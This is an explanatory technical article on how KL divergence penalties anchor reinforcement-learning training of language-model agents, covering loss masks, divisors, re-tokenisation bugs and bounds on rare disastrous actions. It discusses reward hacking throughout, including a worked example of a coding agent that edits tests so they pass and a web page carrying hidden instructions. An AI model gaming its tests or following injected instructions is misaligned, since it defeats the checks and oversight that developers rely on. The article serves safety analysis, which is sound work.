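# Where divergence penalties apply in tool-using and multi-agent language-model systems

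## What is a divergence penalty, and why is it counted as a safety measure?

A divergence penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that penalises the model for behaving differently from another model. Developers use it mainly in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more probable. Scoring procedures are imperfect, and training hard against them tends to produce bad answers that score well. Developers commonly use the penalty to guard against this, because it keeps the model close to one whose behaviour they already know.

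The divergence penalty is a safeguard that dates from a time when language models wrote a short piece of text and stopped. They now also search the web, run programs and direct other models, so it matters which parts of this activity the penalty measures.

### The objective

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. In reinforcement learning this rule is the policy: the text so far is the situation and the next token is the action. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from a pretrained model and made two copies. One stayed fixed and served as the reference policy. They trained the other to maximise

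expected reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of a log-ratio over the policy's own answers. The log-ratio for an answer is the logarithm of the policy's probability for that answer divided by the reference's, and averaging it over a sample of the policy's answers estimates the divergence. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The developer picks the coefficient β, which sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of divergence.

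A case with two outcomes shows how the measure behaves. Suppose that on some prompt the reference takes a bad action with probability 0.01 and a harmless one with probability 0.99, and that training has produced a policy that takes each half the time. The divergence is

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) = 1.956 − 0.342 = 1.614 nats

At β = 0.1, that divergence lowers the policy's reward by about 0.16 units. If the reference takes the bad action only once in a million times, the same fifty-fifty policy is 6.2 nats away. The penalty is much smaller for dropping a rare action than for making it common. A policy that never takes the bad action is only 0.01 nats from the first reference.

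### PPO and GRPO

Training can't sum the log-ratio over every possible answer, so it uses samples. The software records each attempt at a task as a trajectory, which for a plain chatbot is just the prompt and the answer.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed proximal policy optimization (PPO) on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO proceeds in rounds. In each round, the current policy produces a batch of trajectories, and the software estimates an advantage for each action, meaning how much better things went than a second network had predicted. The optimiser then makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowering the probability of the others. A clipping rule discourages large changes within a round. Once an action's probability has moved by more than a set fraction (20 per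 cent, say) in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not increase the objective that the optimiser is maximising.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value network. The policy answers the same question many times (64 in the DeepSeekMath runs), and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

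PPO and GRPO usually apply the penalty in different places. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO for language models subtracts β times the log-ratio from the reward at each token, while the score for the answer normally comes at the end. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss, which the optimiser minimises. DeepSeekMath did this with β = 0.04.

Whether the penalty is placed in the reward or in the loss affects how the policy is updated. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) derives the average update for each placement when the policy trains on its own fresh samples. Subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward gives, on average, the update that the objective above requires. Putting the same log-ratio directly into the loss gives an average update of zero, so a configuration file can list a positive β even though, on average, nothing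 pulls the policy back towards the reference. GRPO usually uses the estimate ρ − 1 − ln ρ, where ρ is the reference's probability for a token divided by the policy's. Training with this estimate in the loss was stable in the paper's experiments, though its average update differs from the one the objective requires. A nonzero β in a published recipe is therefore only weak evidence of anchoring (holding a policy near a fixed reference with a penalty) until the reader knows where the term is placed.

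### The safety argument

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's answers varied, and it keeps them in the range where the reward model, a network that predicts human judgements, is still reliable. In tasks where people judged only the style of a text, it also kept the text coherent and on topic.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed what happens outside that range in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* by training policies to summarise Reddit posts at various values of β and asking people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, people preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

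The safety argument extends this reasoning from summary quality to actions that nobody could tolerate even once. The penalty applies to a disastrous action that the reference almost never performs, even if the developers never thought of it and the reward favours it by mistake. This is because the penalty depends only on how improbable the action is under the reference, so nobody has to list disasters in advance. A policy that always performs a one-in-a-million action diverges from the reference by 13.8 nats, and one that always performs a one-in-a-billion action diverges by 20.7. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) state in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the base policy stay very unlikely. They add that some other measures of distance can remain small while such an action becomes common. Their theorem concerns how this protection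 can fail when the reference merely imitates trusted people.

The safety argument requires two conditions, which *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states for reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring). The probability of a hack is guaranteed to be small if the reference rarely hacks and the divergence from it is small. If the reference already misbehaves, a tight penalty preserves the misbehaviour. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) similarly argues that, among answers the scorer accepts, the penalty holds the model to the reference's mix of right and wrong ones. This helps only if training would otherwise have reached a worse mix.

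How small the divergence has to be is easier to judge from a result by Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They began with what happens if there is no penalty. The policy that maximises expected reward then puts all its probability on the single best-scoring text, or on a few texts if several tie, and the variety of the original model is gone. With the penalty, the best policy has a simple form:

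policy(x) = reference(x) · exp(reward(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Korbak and colleagues read this as a Bayesian update. The reference is the prior belief, the reward is the evidence, and β controls how strongly the evidence counts. On this view the penalty has a principled job, since it is what makes training revise the original model instead of replacing it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a safety paper about using models as predictors, takes the result as a reason to favour KL penalties, although it also notes that in practice they often change little compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence.

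The formula also shows that a large enough error in the reward will overcome the penalty. Suppose a bad action has probability one in a million under the reference and earns one unit more reward than the alternative. At β = 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of exp(10), about 22,000, and the best policy takes it roughly 2 per cent of the time. At β = 0.05, the factor is exp(20), and the best policy takes it 99.8 per cent of the time.

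Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a related kind of agent, the quantilizer, which has a firmer limit on expected harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as what a human would be likely to do. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top slice, measured by probability under the trusted distribution. If the slice is the top 10 per cent, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under that distribution. The expected harm from relying on the agent is therefore at most ten times the expected harm from relying on the trusted distribution, whatever form the harm takes.

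Quantilizers and KL penalties both limit how far a policy can optimise away from a trusted distribution, but their guarantees are quite different. A top-10-per-cent quantilizer has a KL divergence of exactly ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, from its trusted distribution. It caps each action's probability at ten times the trusted value, so a one-in-a-million action stays at or below one in a hundred thousand. A different policy with the same divergence could take that action about 20 per cent of the time, because KL divergence is an average and can stay low even when one action becomes far more likely.

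Practical results so far also give some reason for caution. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1 on a model being trained against a weak judge, and found similar reward hacking at all four.

### Keeping training stable

Engineers also use KL terms to limit how far a policy drifts during PPO training, a purpose that has little to do with safety. PPO reuses each batch of trajectories several times. With every pass, the policy moves further from the one that produced the batch, so the advantages become a poorer guide for updating it. Schulman and colleagues compared remedies on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was −0.39 with no restraint, 0.82 with clipping, and 0.74 with the best KL penalty.

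The comparison policy in that experiment was the one from just before the update, so it changed each round. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a recent example of this with models trained from scratch, which had no reference model. Its GRPO baseline included a penalty for diverging from the policy that had produced the current batch, and without that penalty, training collapsed when rewards were sparse.

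A penalty measured against a moving reference limits how fast a policy changes, but not how far it can drift in total. A policy that shifts by 0.02 nats per round can end up almost anywhere after a few thousand rounds. The safety argument needs a fixed reference, which some recipes lack. Penalties with fixed and moving references are easy to confuse because they can look alike in a recipe. DeepSeekMath describes an iterative variant of GRPO that resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each iteration. Anyone who claims that a penalty kept a model anchored has to check which reference it used and whether that reference changed during training.

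### From text to action

An agent, in the sense used for language models, is a model whose text makes other software do things. The software around it, the harness, runs a loop. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, describe a simple one for a model that answers questions with a search engine:

1. The model writes its reasoning and then a query between two markers.
2. The harness detects the closing marker, stops the model and sends the query to the search engine.
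3. The harness puts the results between another pair of markers and appends them to the model's context, the text that the model reads before writing its next token.
4. The model continues from there, and the loop repeats until it gives a final answer or uses up its allowance of actions.

If the model writes neither a valid query nor an answer, the harness inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." into the context. The model did not write these words, although they are in the first person. The trajectory now contains both action tokens, which the trained policy wrote, and environment tokens, which came from a tool, a user, a program or another model. Jin and colleagues train only on the action tokens, using a loss mask (a list of ones and zeros) to exclude the search results.

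Larger systems add an orchestrator, a model that divides a task into parts and starts other model instances, called subagents, to do them. Each subagent typically has its own context and tools.

Developers use anchoring for agents too. For instance, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trains with GRPO and a penalty for diverging from a frozen copy of the starting model. The mathematics also extends to agents. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states Korbak and colleagues' equivalence for an agent's whole trajectory, with a distribution over trajectories as the prior.

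The meaning of "improbable under the reference" changes when a policy can use tools or start other models. Ziegler and colleagues' policies wrote 24-token continuations or summaries and then did nothing more, so the probability of the text was the probability of everything the system had done. A reference model also gives a probability to a search query or a shell command, but the effects of that text depend on the machine that runs it and on whatever comes back. Starting another model can take one ordinary sentence. According to MIRI's earlier summary, a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to an unrestrained maximiser if such delegation is bizarre under the trusted distribution, but delegation is routine for an orchestrator. The safety argument therefore needs to specify whether the policy is staying close to what another model would write or to what would happen if that model were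 in charge of the same tools.

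## Which tokens does the penalty count when a model uses tools?

When a model uses tools, the penalty normally counts only the tokens the model wrote. Search results, program output and error messages go into the model's context, but a loss mask keeps them out of the policy loss (the part of the training loss that rewards good actions), and the same mask usually applies to the penalty. Papers often leave this rule out of their formulas, and training software can misplace the boundary between the model's tokens and the tool's.

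### How Search-R1 marks its tokens

Jin and colleagues illustrate their search agent, Search-R1, with a question about where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. The trained model writes some reasoning and then the query "Curious fragrance information" between search tags. Passages retrieved from a copy of Wikipedia appear between information tags and name Britney Spears, so the model searches for her birthplace. It searches a third time to confirm the town's location, then writes "McComb, Mississippi" between answer tags. The three searches and the answer count as four actions, which is the default limit.

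Each token y_t in this trajectory has an indicator, I(y_t), which is 1 if the model generated the token and 0 if the search engine supplied it. The reasoning, the queries, the answer and the tags around them all get a 1, and the Wikipedia passages get a 0. Together these indicators form the loss mask. The definition doesn't cover tokens from other sources, such as the harness's sentence asking for a rethink. That sentence should get a 0, but whoever writes the code has to make sure it does.

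With the mask, the PPO objective for one trajectory is

(1 / Σ I(y_t)) · Σ I(y_t) · min[ r_t · A_t , clip(r_t, 0.8, 1.2) · A_t ]

Here r_t is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the batch, A_t is the advantage, and the clip function keeps r_t between 0.8 and 1.2. The indicator removes retrieved tokens from both the sum and the divisor, so the result is an average over action tokens.

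The GRPO version averages the same expression over five answers to each question and subtracts β · KL(policy ‖ reference), with β = 0.001. The KL term in the formula has no indicator, but Jin and colleagues state in the text that the mask applies there too. For PPO, they give the same β but don't say which tokens the penalty covers. Their overall objective takes the divergence over the whole trajectory, including search results. The masked and unmasked forms are equal if the search engine's output probabilities are the same for both models, because those probabilities then cancel out of the log-ratio.

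Masked tokens still affect training because the model's later output depends on them. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained one agent with a search engine that returned random noise. The agent learned to avoid searching altogether.

### What happened without the mask

Jin and colleagues tested the mask by training the Qwen2.5-7B base model using PPO, with and without the mask. They scored both versions on seven question-answering datasets by how often the answer exactly matched the correct one. The masked version scored higher on every dataset, averaging 0.431 against 0.343. A smaller, three-billion-parameter model gained less from the mask (0.303 against 0.262), and its unmasked version did slightly better on two of the seven datasets.

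This is good evidence for masking the policy loss but provides little evidence about the penalty, because Jin and colleagues did not report a run that masked only one of the two terms. The penalty was also probably too weak to explain much of the difference. At β = 0.001, a trajectory that diverges by 2 nats loses 0.002 of reward, while a correct answer earns 1.

### Totals, averages and the divisor

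Suppose that an agent writes 400 action tokens and reads 3,000 tokens of search results, which is more than Search-R1 allows but modest for a current agent. Suppose also that the log-ratio averages 0.005 nats per action token. There are three ways to report the divergence:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total over action tokens | 400 × 0.005 | 2 nats |
| Mean over action tokens | 2 ÷ 400 | 0.005 nats |
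| Mean with retrieved tokens in the divisor | 2 ÷ 3,400 | 0.0006 nats |

The last figure results from a bug in which the software removes search results from the sum but not from the divisor. It is 8.5 times too small, even though the policy is as far from the reference as before. It also varies with how much text the tool returns. With 200 retrieved tokens instead of 3,000, the same behaviour would give 0.0033.

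How much this harms training depends on whether the policy loss has the same divisor. If it does, both terms shrink by the same factor, so the balance between reward and penalty stays the same, but tasks with long tool outputs influence the update less than tasks with short ones. If only the penalty has the inflated divisor, the effective β is 8.5 times smaller than the configured value.

If the sum also includes the search results, most of the penalty can come from how the policy predicts web pages. For example, if the KL estimate averages 0.01 nats per token over 3,000 retrieved tokens, those tokens add 30 nats to the 2 nats from the agent's own actions.

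The safety argument depends on the total KL divergence. The 13.8 nats for a policy that always takes a one-in-a-million action cover the whole action, however many tokens it takes to write. A mean of 0.005 nats per token in a training log could come from 2 nats over 400 action tokens or 200 nats over 40,000. A total of 2 nats rules out such a policy, but a total of 200 does not. A published per-token KL is therefore hard to interpret without the number of action tokens.

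Libraries offer several divisors for the loss. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* lists the length of each sequence, a constant close to the maximum completion length, and the number of active tokens in either the local or the whole batch. With a constant divisor, tool outputs can still affect the loss indirectly, because in some software the maximum length must also cover tool results. A developer who raises that maximum from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens to fit them also makes the divisor eight times as large.

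### One mask or two?

In Hugging Face's training library TRL, one mask normally governs both the policy loss and the penalty. The trainer, in *grpo_trainer.py*, assigns a 1 to each token the model writes and a 0 to each token of a tool result. At each token, it adds β times the KL estimate to the policy loss and multiplies the sum by the mask, so tool-result tokens contribute to neither term.

The 2026 code has two exceptions. First, if a tool result makes the conversation too long for the model to read, the trainer truncates the text and marks the remaining tool tokens with a 1, as though the model had written them. A separate option drops truncated trajectories from the loss, but Unsloth recommends leaving it off because of "some KL issues". Second, the luspo loss type multiplies by the number of action tokens instead of by the mask, so with a positive β, the KL estimates for tool tokens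 stay in the average.

verl, an open-source library behind many agent projects, also masks the policy loss. Its advantage calculation for PPO skips tool outputs, so credit for a correct answer passes over the search results to the query that produced them. *PPO GRPO GSPO DAPO的Loss计算与代码实现*, a Chinese-language guide to the code, includes the function that subtracts the penalty from the reward, and this function loads the same mask as the policy loss. For a penalty in the loss, the coverage depends on which mask the calling code passes to the averaging function. The library also has a simpler function that subtracts the log-ratio at every position and takes no mask. Combining it with verl's GRPO code would count tool outputs, because that code adds up the rewards at all positions.

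Other libraries make it easier for the policy loss and the KL term to cover different tokens. XTuner has a separate set of per-token weights for each. PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library lets the developer choose the mask. One choice excludes only padding, the filler that makes all sequences in a batch equally long, so tool outputs would count. The library also has an optional threshold that removes any token whose log-ratio to the reference is too large, so the mask can also exclude the action tokens that have moved furthest from the reference.

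Documentation does not always specify which tokens the penalty counts. The AI company Thinking Machines repeated the Search-R1 experiment with its training service, Tinker. The company's *Replicating Search-R1 with Tinker* names the policy loss but specifies neither a mask nor a KL penalty.

This matters only if the developer turns the penalty on. By default, TRL sets β to zero and does not load a reference model. The verl configuration also turns the KL loss off by default, with a comment to turn it on for GRPO. A library's support for masked penalties is therefore not evidence that a model trained with it had a penalty.

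Formulas in papers can be less clear than the code about which tokens the penalty counts. *AlphaApollo* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solves mathematics problems with tools. Its formula restricts the policy loss to the model's output but writes the penalty as β · KL(policy ‖ reference), with no token index or mask. The system is built on verl, so the penalty probably covers the same tokens as the policy loss, but the formula alone doesn't show this. The policy loss also averages within each turn and then across turns. In a trajectory with a 20-token tool call and a 380-token turn of reasoning, each tool-call token therefore counts 19 times as much as each reasoning token. The formula doesn't show whether the penalty is weighted the same way.

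*MCPDisCo* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the mask further, into one for reasoning and one for tool calls and final answers, each with its own reward. Both masks exclude tool outputs. The paper's main equations cover only the reward terms, and the penalty appears in an appendix.

### Where the boundary goes wrong

A mask is correct only if the software can identify exactly which tokens the model wrote. Chat software usually stores a conversation as a list of messages, and a chat template turns that list into the single string the model reads. After each turn, training code often decodes the model's tokens into text, looks for a tool call, adds the result to the list, and converts the whole list back into tokens. *Agentic RL* (Gallouédec and Rasul, 2026) explains two things that go wrong with this approach.

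The converted list is a single sequence of tokens with no record of who wrote each one, so the developer has to rebuild the mask by searching for the markers that separate messages, which differ between model families. *Multi-turn Rollout Support* describes a partial remedy in verl, which applies the template with and without the newest message and tokenises only the difference.

The tokens can also change when software converts the model's text back into tokens. A model may write "hello" as "he" followed by "llo", while the tokeniser converts the same text into a single token. Extracting a tool call and writing it out again can alter spaces, capital letters or the order of the arguments. verl's *Agent Loop* reports such mismatches in the developers' own training runs. When this happens, the optimiser adjusts the probabilities of tokens that the model never produced. Tokenising only the newest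 message does not prevent it, because the software still converts the model's text back into tokens.

Re-tokenisation can badly distort the penalty. According to PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, the estimate that GRPO usually uses, ρ − 1 − ln ρ, is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the policy. Here ρ is the reference's probability for a token divided by the policy's. Suppose that re-tokenising introduces a token that the model didn't write, to which the policy gives a probability of one in 100,000 and the reference one in 10,000. Then ρ is 10, and the estimate for this one token is 10 − 1 − 2.3 = 6.7 nats, more than the 2 nats from all 400 action tokens in the earlier example.

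Gallouédec and Rasul recommend never re-encoding decoded tokens. In their approach, the harness keeps the model's original tokens in a running list, decodes a copy to look for tool calls, and appends only the tokens of each tool result. It extends the mask at the same time, so the mask needs no rebuilding later. TRL's own GRPO trainer re-tokenised conversations during tool use until a fix in March 2026.

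This method requires the chat template to leave earlier text unchanged when a tool result is added. Gallouédec and Rasul checked 19 families of open models, and 18 passed. The exception was Qwen3, whose template adds an empty reasoning block before a tool call in the last message, then removes it when the tool result is added. Changing one line of the template fixed this.

Keeping the original tokens is not enough when an agent rewrites its own history. Long-running coding agents replace dozens of old turns with a short summary when their context fills up, and some reasoning models discard their earlier reasoning. The model then continues from a context that does not match the tokens it sampled. A summary from a subagent causes the same mismatch. Gallouédec and Rasul suggest treating everything up to the last rewrite as a prompt, with a mask of 0, and training only on what follows. They warn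 that this can leave only a few hundred tokens to train on out of tens of thousands.

For anchoring, omitting these tokens is more serious than omitting tool outputs, because they include the agent's own actions. Suppose an agent deletes a user's files and then summarises its history. Under this scheme, the penalty on that trajectory does not count the deletion, however improbable it was under the reference. The penalty may still discourage deletions through shorter trajectories that contain no rewrite. A developer could also avoid the gap by making each stretch between rewrites a separate training sample, with the context the model actually read as its prompt.

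### Training on tool outputs deliberately

A developer may also include environment tokens to teach the model to predict what its tools will return. For example, an agent that can predict that a test will fail might fix the program before running it. The natural loss for this is the pretraining loss, −ln policy(token), applied to the tool's output.

Prediction training and a divergence penalty have opposing effects. Suppose a command fails 60 per cent of the time, but the reference assigns failure a 10 per cent probability. Prediction training moves the policy's forecast towards 60 per cent, where the loss is lowest. A divergence penalty on the same tokens moves it back towards 10 per cent, and so penalises the policy for learning how its environment works.

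The unmasked Search-R1 runs did neither of these things. A policy loss weights each token by its advantage, so without a mask it makes retrieved passages more probable when the outcome is better than expected and less probable when it is worse, even though the passages are equally real in both cases. The lower scores in those runs are therefore no evidence against teaching a model to predict its tools' outputs with a suitable loss. Even so, Zhou and colleagues also exclude tool outputs from their supervised training, which uses the pretraining loss.

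Prediction training and anchoring can be combined by using separate masks, so that the prediction loss counts only tool-output tokens and the penalty counts only action tokens. The two would still interact, because the same weights produce both the predictions and the actions. Learning to predict a tool's outputs could change how the model uses that tool, and the penalty would then apply to that change.

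## Does leaving out tool outputs weaken the penalty?

Leaving out tool outputs does not weaken the penalty, as long as the tools respond in the same way whichever model uses them. The outputs then add nothing to the divergence between two agents, so a penalty on the action tokens alone covers the agent's whole behaviour, including what its tools do. The penalty limits how often the trained agent can cause an outcome that the reference agent rarely causes. This limit is useful when the total divergence is well below one nat, but a long trajectory can accumulate hundreds of nats, at which point the limit rules out almost nothing. Common training losses also penalise something weaker than the total divergence.

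### Why the tool outputs cancel

If a₁, a₂ and so on are the model's turns in a trajectory, and o₁, o₂ and so on are the tool outputs that follow them, the probability of the whole trajectory is a product:

policy(a₁) · environment(o₁) · policy(a₂) · environment(o₂) · …

Each factor is the probability of one piece of text given everything before it. An environment factor can therefore depend on the agent's earlier actions, such as saving a file three turns ago.

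If the reference ran the agent instead, every policy factor would become a reference factor, and the environment factors would stay as they are. Dividing the first product by the second cancels them, and taking the logarithm leaves

log-ratio of the trajectory = Σ ln [ policy(aᵢ) / reference(aᵢ) ]

The average of this over the policy's own trajectories is the trajectory's KL divergence. Splitting each turn into tokens gives

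KL(trajectory) = expected sum, over the action tokens, of KL(policy ‖ reference) at each token

Tang and Munos (2025) state this result for plain text in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, and Cohen and colleagues state it for an agent's whole lifetime of actions and observations.

The cancellation helps because nobody can write down the probability that a search engine returns a particular page. The developer also doesn't have to run the reference with the tools, only compute its probabilities for the tokens the policy wrote, in the contexts the policy reached. *HiMPO* (2026), a training method for agents that manage their own memory on long tasks, for example, leaves tool outputs out of the loss. At each action token, the policy and a frozen copy of the initial model are given the same context.

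A numerical example illustrates the cancellation. A coding agent either runs the project's tests or skips them. The tests fail 30 per cent of the time, and after a failure the agent either fixes the code or edits the tests so that they pass. The policy runs the tests with probability 0.8 and the reference with probability 0.5. After a failure, the policy edits the tests with probability 0.4 and the reference with probability 0.1.

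| Trajectory | Under the policy | Under the reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the tests | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Run, pass | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 1.6 |
| Run, fail, edit the tests | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096 | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.015 | 6.4 |
| Run, fail, fix the code | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.144 | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.135 | 1.07 |

Averaging the logarithms of the ratios, weighted by the policy's probabilities, gives 0.27 nats. Calculating the divergence from the actions alone gives the same total. The choice to run the tests adds 0.19 nats. The choice after a failure has a divergence of 0.31 nats, but it arises in only 24 per cent of the policy's trajectories, so it adds 0.07. The failure rate affects how often the second choice comes up, but there is no separate term for the test results.

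### What unmasked tool text would add

If the software also took the log-ratio on tool outputs, it would be comparing how well the two models predict the tool. The expected log-ratio on a tool output is

KL(environment ‖ reference) − KL(environment ‖ policy)

The first term is the reference's prediction error and the second is the policy's. The difference is positive when the policy predicts the tool's output better than the reference does, and negative when its predictions are worse.

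The earlier command fails 60 per cent of the time, but the reference expects it to fail 10 per cent of the time. If the penalty covered tool outputs, a policy that had learned the true rate would receive an average penalty of 0.75 nats per run. A policy that predicted a 1 per cent failure rate, which is less accurate than the reference, would receive an average bonus of 1.34 nats. If the penalty were part of the reward, it would also distort the choice of tools, because the agent would be rewarded for calling tools whose outputs it predicts badly.

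GRPO's usual estimate, ρ − 1 − ln ρ, can't go negative, so it never becomes a bonus. The penalty would be 0.75 nats for the accurate forecast and 4.0 for the bad one. A model can change its forecast of a tool's output without acting any differently, so neither version measures what the agent does. Masking the tool text removes this error from the penalty.

### From trajectories to outcomes

Developers care more about what happens in the world, such as a deleted database, than about the text of a trajectory. The data-processing inequality, a standard result, connects the two. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) states it as the rule that passing two distributions through the same function never increases the KL divergence between them, and applies it to whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem is correct. The inequality also holds when the later steps are random, provided they work the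 same way for both agents. It can therefore still apply when the outcome depends on a server that runs the agent's commands, a person who reads its email, or another agent that acts on its report.

Cohen and colleagues interpret KL divergence as the expected amount of evidence an observer would gain about which of the two policies was acting, when the first was acting. Anyone who has the full trajectory can already work out or simulate its consequences, so the consequences can't provide more evidence than the trajectory did.

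In the coding example, the policy edits the tests in 9.6 per cent of trajectories, and the reference does so in 1.5 per cent. The divergence between those two rates is 0.10 nats, less than the 0.27 nats between the two distributions over full trajectories.

The remaining 0.17 nats come from differences that have no effect on whether the agent edits the tests. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) uses the same kind of split for an agent's text and the actions that the harness reads from it:

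KL(text) = KL(actions) + expected KL(wording, given the action)

An agent may have several ways to write the same command. If they all earn the same reward and have the same effects, the best policy under the penalty uses these wordings in the same proportions as the reference and diverges from it only in which actions it chooses.

Masking tool outputs doesn't create a gap in the penalty, but masking action tokens does. This happens, for instance, when an agent summarises its history and the training software drops the turns before the summary.

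### How much a given divergence allows

The data-processing inequality gives a limit on any bad event. Let p be the event's probability under the reference, q its probability under the policy, and K the trajectory KL. Then

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ K

The table gives the largest q that satisfies this for several values of K.

| Trajectory KL | Reference causes the event once in a million tasks | Once in a billion tasks |
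|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 3 nats | 26% | 17% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 52% |

A budget of 3 nats allows a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference to happen in about 26 per cent of tasks. Even a budget of 0.01 nats allows it about 1,600 times as often as the reference does. At 3 nats, making the disaster a thousand times rarer under the reference lowers the limit only to 17 per cent, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the disaster's probability under the reference.

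If the disaster depends only on what the agent writes, some policy reaches the limit these figures give. That policy behaves exactly like the reference except that it causes the disaster more often, so all of the allowed divergence goes into that one change. In a typical trained policy, most of the divergence would come from other changes, such as a different style of reasoning. A developer can't tell from the KL figure alone which kind of policy training has produced.

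### What the bound assumes

The bound assumes that the two agents it compares act in the same environment. A subagent that runs on the trained weights breaks this assumption because it changes whenever the policy does. The expected KL also depends on the environment in which the developer measures it. If the tests in the coding example always failed, the choice between fixing the code and editing the tests would come up far more often, and the trajectory KL would rise from 0.27 to 0.44 nats without any change to either model.

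A much larger difference can go unnoticed if it comes from rare inputs. If one training task in 10,000 includes a web page with hidden instructions, and the policy's response to the page diverges from the reference's by 10 nats, the page adds only 0.001 nats to the training average. In a deployment where every task includes such a page, it would add 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by defining the constraint with the worst possible sequence of observations, which gives 0.44 nats in the coding example whatever the real failure rate. A training run can't compute this quantity because it includes only the observations that come up.

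The reference must also be unlikely to cause the event at any point in a task. If it makes a disastrous tool call once in a million calls, and each task involves 1,000 calls, it does so in roughly one task in a thousand. A divergence of 3 nats then allows the policy to make such a call in at most 53 per cent of tasks, compared with 26 per cent if the reference did so in one task in a million.

It is also not enough for the reference to closely imitate people who would never cause the event. In a simple case from Cohen and colleagues, a trusted person never takes some action, the reference takes it with a small probability, and the trained policy copies the reference exactly. The person and the policy are both close to the reference, but the policy's KL divergence from the person is infinite.

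Finally, the total has to be small, and a penalty doesn't guarantee that. The coefficient β sets a price for divergence and no maximum. It does imply a rough ceiling for the best policy. The reference itself pays no penalty, so the best policy must gain at least as much reward as it pays:

β · KL ≤ gain in expected reward

If rewards run from 0 to 1, the KL can't exceed 1/β. *HiMPO* uses β = 0.001, as did Jin and colleagues when they trained their search agent. At that value, the limit is 1,000 nats. To guarantee a KL of at most 3 nats this way, a developer would need a β of at least one third.

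GRPO's ceiling is higher still. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when answers are simply right or wrong, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes training maximise 2 · arcsin √s for each question instead of the success rate s. This target ranges from 0 to 3.14, so the ceiling is 3.14/β, or about 3,100 nats at β = 0.001. Actual runs may end up far below these ceilings, but a developer can only find out by measuring the total.

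### Long trajectories

Trajectory KL is a sum over action tokens, so it grows with task length unless the policy moves closer to the reference at each token. At the earlier mean of 0.005 nats per token, 100,000 action tokens add up to 500 nats. The bound then constrains only events whose probability under the reference is below about 10⁻²¹⁷. Keeping the same agent within 3 nats would require a mean of 0.00003 nats per token.

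Limiting the KL divergence at every token also limits it over the whole sequence, but the sequence limit loosens as the text gets longer. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), which studies text that switches between a base model and its reinforcement-trained version, sums over tokens to get a sequence limit equal to the token limit multiplied by the expected number of tokens.

A similar difficulty arises in work on training stability. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, studies the error that results when the software that generates trajectories and the software that trains on them assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Classical bounds on this error grow with the square of the trajectory's length, so they become 10,000 times looser when a trajectory becomes 100 times longer. The paper derives one bound that grows only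 in proportion to length, and it proposes discarding every trajectory in which the mismatch is too large at any token. This method limits the mismatch within a training run but does not limit drift from a fixed reference.

An agent could reach a total of 500 nats by learning to reason in shorter sentences while taking the same actions as before, so that total isn't evidence that the agent is dangerous. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the penalty falls mainly on long generated text and barely on short decisions, though how many nats a decision such as delegating a task adds is a separate question. Developers who could measure the divergence between actions and ignore wording might get a much smaller total and a useful bound. They would have to add up the probabilities of every way to write the same action, which is feasible for a menu of ten commands but not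 for free-form text.

### Averages instead of totals

Training software often averages the divergence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that some systems divide the KL by sequence length, partly because the total can depend on how the tokeniser splits words. *CoEM* (2026), a method for agents that read long documents in pieces, averages the divergence over the contexts in which the policy wrote a token.

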